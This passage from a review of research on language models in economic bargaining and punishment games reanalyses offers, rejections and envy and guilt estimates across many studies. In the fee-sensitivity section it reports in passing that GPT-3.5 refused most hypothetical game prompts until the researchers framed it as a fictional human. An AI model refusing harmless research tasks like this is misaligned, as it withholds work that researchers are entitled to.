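The January 2026 version of the paper listed the forgone payoff as its third main finding. In the latest revision, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Araujo and Uhlig's third finding is instead that the seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk that the responder will refuse.

The models' rationales support this reading. Mistral-7B, advising someone with $10 to divide with an AI, suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9 to maximize the chance of a payoff above zero. Many rationales described rejection as the main danger and fairness as a way to avoid it. If these rationales reflect what produced the offers, "altruistic" is a misleading name for this mode, because the model is trying to avoid rejection and giving away far more than that requires.

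Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that a model's stated reason for an offer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Some of the rationales also contained mistakes in game theory. A few appealed to "tit-for-tat" in a game with only one round, and others called a generous split a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

The models' answers as responders don't justify so much caution either. Mistral-7B offered 62% on average, but the average minimum it would accept was 47%, so an equal split would have been a safe offer to a responder like itself. If the risk of rejection explained the models' offers, they should also offer less in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, than in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues found that only five of their ten models did.

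Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment in the consumer products ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, and found none of the extreme modes. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, and the minimum offers they would accept fell as the stakes rose. They offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was human, and set minimums 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a human.

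All five also forwent between 25% and 63% of the feasible payoff. By Araujo and Uhlig's measure, a proposer who offers a person 47% forgoes 29%, so the lower end of Gu's range is about what people give up by making ordinary fair offers.

Gu concludes that successive rounds of training have led models to behave as if they *were* human. The results can be explained without this conclusion. A proposer who knows that people reject low offers should offer them more than it offers a machine. Models could be setting higher minimums because they treat a user's interests differently from their own, although Gu argues that the overall pattern persists when the model isn't acting for a user. It is also hard to attribute the change since Araujo and Uhlig's experiment to newer training, because consumer products differ from the models they ran in more ways than age.

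### Comparing models with human play

Whether a model plays like a person also depends on which human results the researchers use. In *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, a 2025 conference paper, Sreedhar and Chilton cite a figure of 90% for how often people reject an offer of 10%. Henrich and colleagues' figure was 56.5%. A model that rejects such offers 60% of the time is close to the second figure but far more lenient than the first.

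Sreedhar and Chilton had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play five rounds of the ultimatum game with $1 at stake, and compared the results with ranges from published human experiments. They made each player either "greedy" or "fair". In the first round, a fair responder had to accept 40 cents or more and reject anything less. A greedy responder had to reject any offer of 50 cents or less. After a rejection, proposers had to raise their offers slightly, and responders could become less demanding as the last round approached.

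In one arrangement, the model received a single prompt to write a strategy for each player and then play out the whole game. In the other, two copies of the model played each other, and neither was given the other's personality. The table shows how many of the 40 games in each condition were consistent with the human ranges.

| Model | One model writes both parts | Two copies play each other |
|---|---|---|
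| GPT-3.5 | 42.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 87.5% |

Using one model for both players or a separate copy for each made much more difference than which model was used. Most failures were in the strategies written before play, rather than in the play itself. When one model wrote both parts, it often left gaps in the proposer's strategy, such as not specifying what to offer after an acceptance. It did worst when both players were greedy. Only 10% of GPT-4's games passed in that case, compared with 80% when two separate copies of GPT-4 played the same personalities.

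These scores mostly measure whether GPT-4 can stay in a role, so they provide little evidence of how often it rejects low offers when it has no assigned role. In one failed strategy, a greedy responder accepted anything above 40 cents, which is quite ordinary for a person. The five rounds also give a responder a selfish reason to reject a low offer, because losing a few cents in the first round may bring better offers in the next four.

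Sreedhar and Chilton's prompts named the game but never explained its rules, and both models could still apply them. The two researchers doubt that the models were repeating published examples, since a model doing so should also have succeeded when it wrote both players' parts. But a model could reproduce how people usually play and still fail to write two complete strategies at once. A disguised version of the game would be a better test.

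### What an average can hide

Suppose three responders each receive five offers, of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The first rejects the two lowest, the second rejects the two highest, and the third rejects two at random. All three reject 40% of the offers, but only the first plays like a typical person.

Some models, including GPT-5 mini and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, accept all or nearly all offers. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o would accept as little as $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs. Averaging such a model with one that rejects anything below half gives a threshold that would be plausible for a human, but that neither model has. The same thing can happen within one model. The 36% average for Llama-3.2-3B combines minimums of at least half with much lower ones, which it gave when playing on its own behalf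 against another AI.

Other models have a threshold in the human range. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between DeepSeek-V3 and people as responders. GPT-4's human Jerry and text-davinci-002's characters also rejected low offers and accepted fair ones. These models may resemble people only on average. In a group of people, some accept anything and others insist on half, whereas Araujo and Uhlig's models mostly repeated the same answer to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues also replaced open questions with multiple choice in a set of games that included the ultimatum game, and each of their four models changed its answers significantly in about half of the games.

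Third, a model may reject offers that favour it. Researchers who ask only for the minimum acceptable offer will miss this, because they treat every offer above that minimum as accepted. They have to present generous offers too, as Aher and colleagues did. The largest model they tested accepted nearly all offers above half, while the smallest ones rejected generous and stingy offers alike. Some of Henrich and colleagues' human responders also rejected generous offers.

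In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over $10 as greedy, fair or selfless players. Each rejection led to another offer, for up to five rounds. They ran 2,700 games with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and the same distilled DeepSeek model that Araujo and Uhlig used. Two fair players always reached a deal, and two greedy players did so in 93.7% of games. Selfless proposers, who were supposed to keep 30% or less, had more variable results.

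Yadav and colleagues later added Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 nano. When proposers were selfless, the acceptance rate of one of these models fell as low as 30%. The roles can explain why a responder would turn down most of the money. A selfless responder was supposed to take 40% or less, and a fair one exactly half, so either could reject 80% by following the instructions. The first four rejections also cost nothing, so they are closer to haggling than to costly punishment.

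### Rejecting on somebody's behalf

A model that rejects a poor offer on its user's behalf gives up the user's money, so it matters whether people think this is acceptable. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,505 Americans to rate how socially appropriate it was to reject each possible offer, from 0 to 10 out of 10. One group rated a game between two people. A second group rated a game in which the responder had delegated the decision to a language model, and a third rated one in which the proposer had delegated theirs.

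Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the rating that most others in their group chose. Economists use this method to measure shared norms because it rewards people for reporting what they think others approve of, not just what they approve of themselves. Niszczota and Antoniou converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

Across all offers, participants rated rejections by a model and by a person about equally. The researchers had predicted that people would object to rejections by a model, because people tend to see machines as tools that should take what they are given. For offers of 0, 1 and 2, the model's rejection scored about 0.1 lower, but these differences were not significant after a correction for testing 11 offers. The study could easily have missed a small objection to rejections by a model, but its results make a strong one unlikely.

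People judged models that divide money more harshly. In a separate experiment, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom about the dictator game. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice both for a person and for a model acting on a person's behalf. But for every gift from £0 to £7 out of £10, they rated the model's choice as less appropriate than the same choice by a person. The gap was widest, at about 0.2, for a gift of £4.

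In the American experiment, participants thought it about as acceptable to reject a low offer from a model as one from a person. But they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer of 6 or more out of 10 when it came from a model, and the gap in ratings reached 0.17 for an offer of the whole sum. These ratings measure what participants thought appropriate, not what they would do, and few people would actually refuse free money. Still, a model that gives away most of its user's money to secure a deal may gain less goodwill than a person would with the same offer.

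## What offers and rejections imply about envy and guilt

Economists often summarize a player's offers and rejections with two numbers. The envy parameter, α, measures how much the player dislikes having less than another player. The guilt parameter, β, measures how much the player dislikes having more. Two studies of language models have concluded that models have less envy and more guilt than people. The result on guilt is unreliable, because both studies calculated guilt in a way that gives more generous proposers a lower score.

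### What the two parameters predict

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in 1999. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the player's satisfaction, or utility, is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first "max" term is how far the player is behind, or zero if they aren't. The second is how far the player is ahead, or zero if they aren't. With α = 1, having $2 when the other player has $8 is worth 2 − 6 = −4, which is worse than both players having nothing.

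A responder who accepts a share s below half gets 1 − 2s less than the proposer, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her, where α is her envy parameter. Rejecting is worth zero, so she rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α). She rejects offers below a third if α = 1 and below a quarter if α = 0.5. The threshold never reaches half, however large α is, because a responder who gets half is not behind the proposer. A threshold of s implies that α is s / (1 − 2s).

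A dictator who gives away a share p of up to half keeps 1 − p and ends up 1 − 2p ahead, so his utility is (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p). Each extra cent he gives costs him one cent and narrows the gap by two, so he gives half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. No value of β makes a gift of 20% the single best choice, though many people give amounts like that. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) acknowledge this weakness of the formula in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*.

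In the ultimatum game, a proposer with β between 1/2 and 1 also offers half. One with β below 1/2 offers the least he thinks the responder will accept, which may also be half. An ultimatum offer alone therefore can't measure guilt.

The formula can also represent a form of spite, in which a player with a positive α and a negative β dislikes being behind and enjoys being ahead. A player with β above 1 would throw away his own money just to reduce his lead.

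To match earlier ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4 and would reject offers below 44%. They assumed a β of 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the other 40%. When Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 later estimates from 40 articles, the averages were 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β. Someone with an α of 0.47 would reject offers below about 24%. The estimates varied widely, and about 40% of those for α were zero or negative.

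### Guilt scores that fall as offers rise

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) tested nine models, now old, on the ultimatum game. Six could reliably work out both players' payoffs: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and LLaMa 2 13B. These six played both roles with up to $10 to divide, and answered each prompt 100 times. Ross and colleagues concluded that models generally showed less envy and more guilt than people.

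To measure envy, Ross and colleagues found the lowest offer that a model accepted more than half the time and converted it to α with the formula above. This method is reasonable, and most models accepted lower offers than people do. But LLaMa 2 13B rejected every offer, which they treat as an extremely large envy parameter. No amount of envy would make a responder reject an equal split, so something else must explain its answers, perhaps a tendency to write "reject" whatever the offer.

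For guilt, they adapted a method from *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011). That paper used a modified dictator game because the ordinary one shows only whether β is above or below 1/2. Subjects chose between taking £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal payment to both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Someone who switches to the equal payment at £11 each is roughly indifferent between the two options at that point, so 20 − 20β = 11 and β is 0.45. In general, β is one minus the switching point divided by £20.

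Ross and colleagues used this formula but replaced the switching point with the model's average ultimatum offer. In the original task, a lower switching point means the person would give up more money for equality, whereas a lower ultimatum offer means the proposer is stingier. A proposer who offered nothing would therefore get a guilt score of 1, and one who offered everything would get 0.

The table applies the formula to the average offers that Ross and colleagues report, and to the human average from Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis.

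| Proposer | Average offer | Guilt score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| LLaMa 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
| People | 40% | 0.60 |

People score higher on guilt than any of the models. Ross and colleagues concluded the opposite because they compared the models' scores with Fehr and Schmidt's figures for people, which were calculated differently. The models offered more than people typically do, but either guilt or caution could explain this.

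Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on Gemma-7B, with 2 to 10 units of money to divide. They estimate α (envy) at 0.454 and β (guilt) at 0.542, and describe this as the reverse of the human pattern, in which envy is stronger.

The envy estimate doesn't match the model's reported behaviour. A player with an α of 0.454 would reject offers below about 24%, so Gemma should have turned down 1 or 2 out of 10. But Corazzini and colleagues report that its threshold was close to 1 and that it accepted any positive offer. With 10 to divide, a threshold of 1 gives an α of 0.125. Even that is an upper limit, because offers had to be whole numbers, so Gemma was never offered anything between 0 and 1. The higher estimate may come from averaging over different sums. With only 3 to divide, a threshold of 1 gives an α of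 1, because 1 is a third of the money.

The guilt estimate appears to have the same fault as Ross and colleagues' scores. Corazzini and colleagues say they used the average offer to estimate β, and their estimate of 0.542 is one minus an offer of about 46%. When they gave the players male and female names, Gemma offered between 46% and 48% on average.

The supposed human pattern of stronger envy than guilt is doubtful too. Nunnari and Pozzi found it in only 57 of the 140 cases where researchers had estimated both. Gemma's α of 0.454, if it were correct, would be almost the same as their average for humans.

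### Offers with and without the right to reject

Comparing ultimatum offers with dictator gifts separates generosity from caution better, provided that the same player divides the same sum in both games.

Polachek and colleagues did this with ten models. They used the high-stakes design from Andersen and colleagues' experiment in India and added a fifth sum of 200,000 rupees. They prompted each model to respond as if it were human and to imagine that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times for every combination of game, sum and starting wealth. The table shows the average share given away, weighting the five sums equally.

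| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 22% |
| Opus 4.1 | 19% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 49% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 35% |

(These are the paper's names for the models. The version identifiers in its appendix suggest that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5.)

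Only the first five models offered more when the other player could reject. About 15 percentage points of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ultimatum offer seem to come from caution, and the other 22 from generosity. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the remaining five models don't understand what the right to reject means for a proposer.

Guilt can't explain those five either. GPT-4 gave away almost exactly half as a dictator, which requires a β of at least 1/2. A player with β above 1/2 would also offer half in the ultimatum game, whatever he believed about the responder, but GPT-4 offered 22%.

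The instructions may be partly responsible. Andersen and colleagues wrote theirs to draw out low offers, and Polachek and colleagues kept the wording. Those instructions explain that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. The dictator prompt also points out that the smallest gift leaves the proposer with the most money, but it includes no reasoning about a responder. Some models may have followed the advice more closely when it came with a longer argument.

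The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering shows how much the prompt can affect its offer. When dividing 20 rupees in one example, it wrote that the instructions were pushing it towards offering 1 rupee. It also wrote that people often reject offers below 20%, and that the prompt had told it to act like a human. After going back and forth many times, it offered 5 rupees, or 25%. Its average offer for that sum was about 6%, so the example isn't typical.

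The same instructions make the human benchmark unusually low. Andersen and colleagues' proposers offered 24% of the smallest sum and 12% of the largest, compared with the usual 40%. Polachek and colleagues found that four models consistently offered more than these proposers, but this doesn't mean the models are more generous than people in general.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Repeating the instruction to respond as a human at the end of the prompt raised Kimi K1.5's ultimatum offers by an estimated 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by 21, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt said they already had money, but having money made no significant difference to people's offers.

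The size of the sum affected the models in odd ways. As a dictator, GPT-5.1 gave away 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, multiplying both payoffs by ten multiplies the utility by ten, so the size of the sum should not affect the share given. Andersen and colleagues' subjects didn't fit this prediction either, but their behaviour changed in a consistent direction as the sum grew. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's ultimatum offers fell steadily.

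### How strong is a model's guilt?

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, estimated envy and guilt from dictator games alone. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The second player could refuse the gift, but the dictator then kept everything, so a refusal never reduced the dictator's payoff.

Most models usually gave away about half. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave little. In a control game, the second player could take whichever of the two portions she preferred, so even a selfish first player should divide the money equally. All eight models that Cook and colleagues report on here did so or came close, which suggests that they understood the basic setup.

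Gemma 3 offered 23% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, but gave nothing in a different experiment where the other player couldn't punish it. It probably made the ultimatum offers out of caution, though the two experiments used different prompts.

To estimate the parameters, Cook and colleagues assumed that a model is most likely to choose the gift with the highest utility, with a "noise" parameter controlling how often it chooses another. They then found the values of envy, guilt and noise that made the observed gifts most likely. They couldn't do this for Gemma 3, because its gifts never varied. Their paper reports logarithms and uses α for guilt and β for envy. Converted from logarithms, the guilt parameter was about 0.2 for Llama 4 Maverick and ranged from 1.5 (Phi 4) to 3.7 (OLMo 2) for the other eight models. Cook and colleagues conclude that all the fitted models except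 Maverick dislike inequality more than people typically do.

Taken literally, a guilt parameter above 1 means that a model would burn its own money to avoid being ahead, but the experiment didn't test this. It also can't measure the strength of guilt, because each extra dollar the dictator keeps puts him exactly two dollars further ahead. Strong guilt with a lot of noise therefore predicts the same gifts as weaker guilt with less noise.

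For example, the estimates for Phi 4 are 1.48 for guilt, 1.82 for envy and 0.31 for noise. Halving the noise and changing guilt to 0.99 and envy to 0.66 gives every possible gift exactly the same probability. Phi 4 mostly gave half, so its guilt is above 1/2 if the formula applies to it. To find out how far above, a researcher would have to vary how much the giver must give up for an equal split, as Blanco and colleagues did.

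For some models, the implied guilt parameter also changed with the role the prompt gave them. Mistral Small 3.2 gave away about 51% when told to act as the first player, but recommended giving about 6% when advising that player. With the same change of role, Llama 4 Scout's figure fell from about 45% to 1%. The higher figures imply a guilt parameter of around 1/2 or more, and the lower ones imply a parameter below 1/2.

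Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a foreign exchange trade. A trader could offer a buyer a discount but would get the full market price if the buyer refused. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. The payoffs had the same structure, but people, too, might see less reason to share money with an institutional buyer than with another player in a bargaining game. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly because it kept them from recalling published research on dictator games. When Phi 4 explained a gift it made in the ordinary dictator game, it cited the offers that people commonly accept, even though acceptance made no difference to its payoff.

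### Inconsistent choices and mistaken motives

All these estimates assume that the player chooses consistently. Blanco and colleagues had to exclude 11 of their 72 subjects because they lacked a single switching point in the dictator task or a single lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game. Ross and colleagues' rule for models can hide the same problem. A model that accepted every offer 51% of the time would have a threshold of zero and therefore no measured envy, even though the size of the offer didn't affect its answers.

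*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a safer procedure to measure attitudes to risk. It first checks which basic rules of consistent choice each model follows and removes any bias towards an option's position in the list, before estimating the model's risk aversion. Every model it tested was risk-averse, though to very different degrees. Risk aversion could also explain large ultimatum offers, since a risk-averse proposer will offer more to avoid rejection even if he feels no guilt.

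A consistent threshold may also come from retaliation, which produces the same α as envy. Nunnari and Pozzi found higher estimates of human envy in games where players respond to each other than in tasks where one person chooses alone, as one would expect if some of this "envy" is retaliation. Simple choices between two allocations of points avoid the problem because there is no unfair offer to retaliate against.

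A person's envy and guilt parameters do not always predict their choices in other games. Blanco and colleagues used each person's parameters to predict their choices in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The predictions were fairly good for the group as a whole but often poor for individuals. If a language model's parameters from one game fail to predict its behaviour in another, that is therefore weak evidence that the model differs from people.

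Mistakes can also look like preferences. A model that puts little into a shared pot may give little weight to its partner's payoff, or it may have failed to account for later rounds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate both together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about managing a shared resource. The partner was a simple program, and the prompt explained how it would play.

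Abels and colleagues describe a model's preferences with a formula that has weights for its own money, its partner's money, the gap between them and the environment. A second set of parameters covers ways the model's choices can fail to follow those preferences, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the last choice or choosing at random. The researchers calculated how likely the observed choices were under many combinations of preferences and mistakes, and gave more weight to the combinations that made those choices more likely.

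They tested this approach on models instructed to hold particular priorities, such as caring only about their own money. Their predictions for new scenarios were worse when they estimated preferences but assumed almost perfect decisions. A combined estimate from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model pursued its instructed priorities perfectly. Something about the models' behaviour therefore carried over between these games.

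The models' behavior in simple choice tasks, including divisions of money like those in a dictator game, carried over much less to the three games. Without instructions about priorities, the models gave their own and their partner's money about equal weight in the simple tasks, but gave their partner's money almost no weight in the games. The gap remained in the last round, when the models had no future rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. So a model that looks generous as a dictator may behave selfishly in a game where its partner also makes choices.

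The estimated dislike of inequality was close to zero in both settings, unlike in Cook and colleagues' experiment. But Abels and colleagues give the gap between players the same weight whether the model is ahead or behind, so they can't separate envy from guilt. They also acknowledge that their method may not uniquely separate preferences from mistakes, and that they tried only one wording of each game. Their formula doesn't allow a negative weight on the partner's money, so a model that wanted its partner to lose money could appear merely selfish.

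## Paying to punish unfairness between two other players

The third-party punishment game rules out personal revenge, so it is better than the ultimatum game for testing whether a model enforces a norm. In the largest experiment of this kind, four models punished in 68% to 86% of trials, while people punished in 35%. High fees discouraged people much more than they discouraged most of the models.

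### Sixty divisions of 30 points

Liu and colleagues collected 796,100 decisions from 1,159 adults and 4,068 model agents (1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). The main experiment compared the agents with 1,017 of the adults, and the other 142 adults took part in a follow-up.

In each of 60 trials, a new pair of players had earned 30 points together, and the first player divided them, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points could accept the division or pay a fee of 0 to 9 points to cut the first player's earnings to zero. The second player's share stayed the same either way.

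The table shows how often each group punished each split, averaged over the ten fees. The rates come from a regression in which Liu and colleagues estimated every combination of split and fee separately.

| Observer | 15:15 | 16:14 | 17:13 | 18:12 | 19:11 | 20:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 15% | 32% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 83% | 91% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 65% | 81% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
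| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

People punished more as the split became more unfair. The models' punishment rates jumped as soon as the split was unequal, then changed much less as it became more unfair. DeepSeek-V3 punished in 82% of trials, close to the 83% (five trials in six) expected from an observer who punished every unequal split and no equal one.

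Spite doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's choices, because it never punished an equal divider even when punishing was free. Envy fits badly too, because an observer with 10 points would already envy an equal divider, who has 15. Punishment also doesn't make the two players more equal, since it turns a 16:14 split into 0:14 and widens the gap from 2 points to 14. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have followed a rule that unequal splits deserve punishment, whether or not the punishment is proportionate.

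The prompt may have supplied that rule. It called the two options "accept" and "punish", and stated that giving exactly 15 may indicate a fair distribution while other allocations are "not absolutely fair". Li and Shirado's prompt didn't use such loaded wording. People in Liu and colleagues' experiment read similar instructions and still punished a 16:14 split only 15% of the time, so the wording doesn't force this response. But a model that uses each sentence of its instructions to infer the right answer could easily treat 15 as the minimum fair amount.

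GPT-3.5 is harder to interpret. It punished equal dividers in about half of the trials, which no fairness norm would justify.

### How much the fee mattered

The next table covers only the five unequal splits and shows how often each group punished when the fee was 0, 5 or 9 of the observer's 10 points.

| Observer | Free | 5 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 92% | 95% |
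| o3-mini | 99% | 79% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 91% | 88% |

DeepSeek-V3 would give up nine-tenths of its points to punish someone who had kept 17 out of 30. GPT-3.5 punished more as the fee for punishing rose, possibly because it received different instructions. It refused more than 90% of the prompts until the researchers added a message saying that it was a fictional human in a hypothetical task with no real consequences.

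The size of the stakes probably doesn't explain why most of the models were less sensitive to the fee. The human players had almost nothing at stake and still responded strongly to the fee, while the models' prompt gave the amounts in dollars and included a promise to pay out the earnings.

How insensitive the models were to the fee also depends on the measure. o3-mini accepted fewer than 1% of unequal splits when punishment was free and 35% when it cost 9 points, so the fee clearly affected its choices. In another of Liu and colleagues' regressions, which uses the odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of accepting), the fee affected o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 slightly more than it affected people. Both models still punished most of the time at the highest fee because their punishment rates were so close to 100% when punishment was free.

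The claim that cost affects models' choices less than people's rests partly on a different analysis. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each choice from the unfairness of the split, the fee and the observer's stated emotions, and calculated how much each contributed to the predictions. The fee's share was 31% for people, 28% for GPT-3.5, 27% for o3-mini, 21% for DeepSeek-R1 and 11% for DeepSeek-V3. The gap between people and o3-mini is small, and it reversed when the researchers left the human participants' profiles out of the prompts, which raised the fee's share for o3-mini to 44%. The finding is much more secure for DeepSeek-V3, whose figure was low with or without the profiles.

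In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same 60-trial design and recruited 54 people for comparison. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unfair splits, and the fee had little effect on its choices. Llama-3-8B punished often, but neither the split nor the fee affected its choices much. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished.

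The two experiments gave different results for GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues report that it and GPT-4o punished unfair dividers but not fair ones, and that people punished at a similar average rate. The two teams share members and used the same game, so their matching results for DeepSeek-V3 are not an independent replication.

### Does a stated emotion guide the choice?

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people and models to rate their feelings twice per trial, once about the split and once after choosing. The ratings used one scale from −100 (most negative) to 100 (most positive) and another for how intense the feeling was.

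The models' ratings differed sharply between when they punished and when they accepted. DeepSeek-V3's first rating averaged −23 when it later punished and 54 when it later accepted, compared with −6 and 2 for people. Among the unequal splits, the correlation between the first rating and punishment, adjusted for the fee, was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, but only −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

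People and three of the models also gave more positive ratings after punishing than before. Liu and colleagues compare the models' larger increase to the "warm glow" that people get from doing good. But ratings that start low have more room to rise. DeepSeek-V3's average rose from −23 to 14 when it punished and from 54 to 62 when it accepted, so it still ended much lower after punishing. GPT-3.5 punished more often than the other models, but its average fell from −44 to −56 when it did.

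An unfair split could lead to both a negative rating and a punishment even if the rating had no effect on the choice. To test whether ratings affected punishment, Liu and colleagues had the models play again without rating their feelings, and ran a shorter version of this comparison with 76 people. Asking for ratings roughly doubled the odds of punishment for people and o3-mini, and multiplied them by more than 5 for DeepSeek-R1, about 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 170 for GPT-3.5. The high punishment rates in the tables are therefore partly due to asking about feelings, which most punishment experiments don't do.

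To test whether any extra task would have had this effect, another 66 people solved simple sums and entered the answers on the same grid that others used for their feelings. This did not change how often they punished. Liu and colleagues report this control only for people, though it was at least as necessary for the models.

They conclude that the link wasn't merely learned from patterns in the training text, and that the models' choices may come from an intermediate emotional state. The first conclusion doesn't follow. The model had to write its first rating before its choice, so the rating became part of the text that the choice depended on. In human writing, people who say an injustice upsets them often act against it. A model that had learned this pattern would punish more after writing "−40", whether or not it had anything like a feeling.

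Emotional language supplied by somebody else can also change a model's judgement. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to descriptions of moral situations and found that negative emotions made models judge the behaviour less acceptable.

The prompt also contained an example of the pattern that the researchers were looking for. To show the model how to format its answer, it gave a first rating of −33, a decision to punish and a second rating of 24. (The version without ratings also used punishment as its example, so the choice of example alone can't explain why ratings increased punishment.)

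People rated the split before they learned the fee, but the models received both at once. DeepSeek-V3's first rating became more negative as the fee rose, so it was not a response to the unfairness alone. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, worked through the problem before answering, so they could have decided to punish first and then given a rating to match.

As the fee rose, emotion ratings predicted the reasoning models' choices better and people's choices less well. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how people and models combine emotion with cost. The pattern may partly reflect how little the models' choices varied at low fees. When punishment was free, both reasoning models punished 99% of unequal splits, so there was almost no variation for the ratings to predict.

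The text of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is also weak evidence. It contained relatively more emotional words than people's explanations, which contained more words about fairness. But in each trial the model was asked for four numbers describing its emotions, so it had to discuss them.

A better test would change the model's first rating before it continued its answer. If replacing −40 with 10 made the model accept the split, that would mean the written number influences the choice. If the choice stayed the same, the rating would look more like a by-product of whatever determined the choice. Neither result would show whether the model has an internal state that works like an emotion. To test that, Liu and colleagues propose looking for emotion-related activity inside the network and tracing its effect on the decision.

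### Punishing to look trustworthy

People may also punish to make a good impression. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) used GPT-4o to recreate a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues on this motive.

The experiment has two stages. In the first, a player with $10 keeps all of it instead of sharing with a second player, and an observer can pay $2 to take $6 from the player who kept the money. In the second, a newcomer decides how much of her own money to send to the observer. The experimenter triples this amount, and the observer decides how much to send back. A newcomer who expects the observer to be honest should send more. In the human experiment, newcomers sent more to observers who had punished, and these observers returned a larger share.

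GPT-4o did not reproduce this pattern at first. When given only a summary of the events and a question about the current situation, it punished every time, so there were no non-punishers to compare with the punishers. Cross and colleagues then added "components" to the agent, which are extra questions that the model answers before deciding. The program adds each answer to the final prompt.

Cross and colleagues first added a persona, such as a charity director who believes in karma or a ruthless executive who cares only about personal gain. Some of these characters did not punish. But the newcomers sent about the same amount to punishers and non-punishers until the researchers added a question about what kind of person the other player was and how they might respond. The table shows the average share of the money that players sent and returned.

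| | People | Personas only | Personas and question about the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62% | 48% | 50% |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Returned by punishers | 45% | 59% | 55% |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37% | 49% | 45% |

The two additions don't provide equally good evidence. The question about the other player did not include the idea that punishers are trustworthy, so GPT-4o had to make that connection itself. But the question did prompt it to consider the other player's past actions, and the main one available was the observer's decision about punishment. GPT-4o could apparently recognize punishment as a possible sign of good character but did not do so without a reminder.

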